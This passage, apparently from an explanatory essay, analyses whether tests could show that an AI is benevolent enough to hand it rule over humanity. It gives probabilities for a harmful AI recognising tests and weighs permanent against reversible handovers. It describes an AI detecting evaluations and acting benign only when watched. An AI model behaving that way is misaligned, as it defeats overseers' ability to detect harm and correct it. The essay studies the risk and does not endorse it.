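| Half the time | 52.5% | 88% |
| Always | 95% | 80% |

In the last case people learn nothing from the test. In the middle case they could run more tests, and after ten passes they would be over 99.9 per cent confident, if a harmful AI's chance of recognising each test were independent of the others. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, because whatever let the AI recognise the first test might also let it recognise the rest.

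Tests matter more because researchers currently can't rely on training to make an AI benevolent. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Ruling humanity would differ greatly from any situation in which researchers had trained or observed an AI.

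How confident people need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether they could undo it. Suppose benevolent machine rule is worth 100, continued human rule 60, and harmful machine rule 0. If people are 80 per cent confident that the machines would be benevolent, a permanent handover is worth 80 on average, so it looks better than keeping control. A handover they could reverse as soon as they noticed harm would be worth almost 92, because they would fall back to 60 instead of 0. But someone who thinks harmful rule could mean extinction might value it at −1,000, and would then need to be more than 96 per cent confident to accept a permanent handover. Only the first row of the test table reaches that level.
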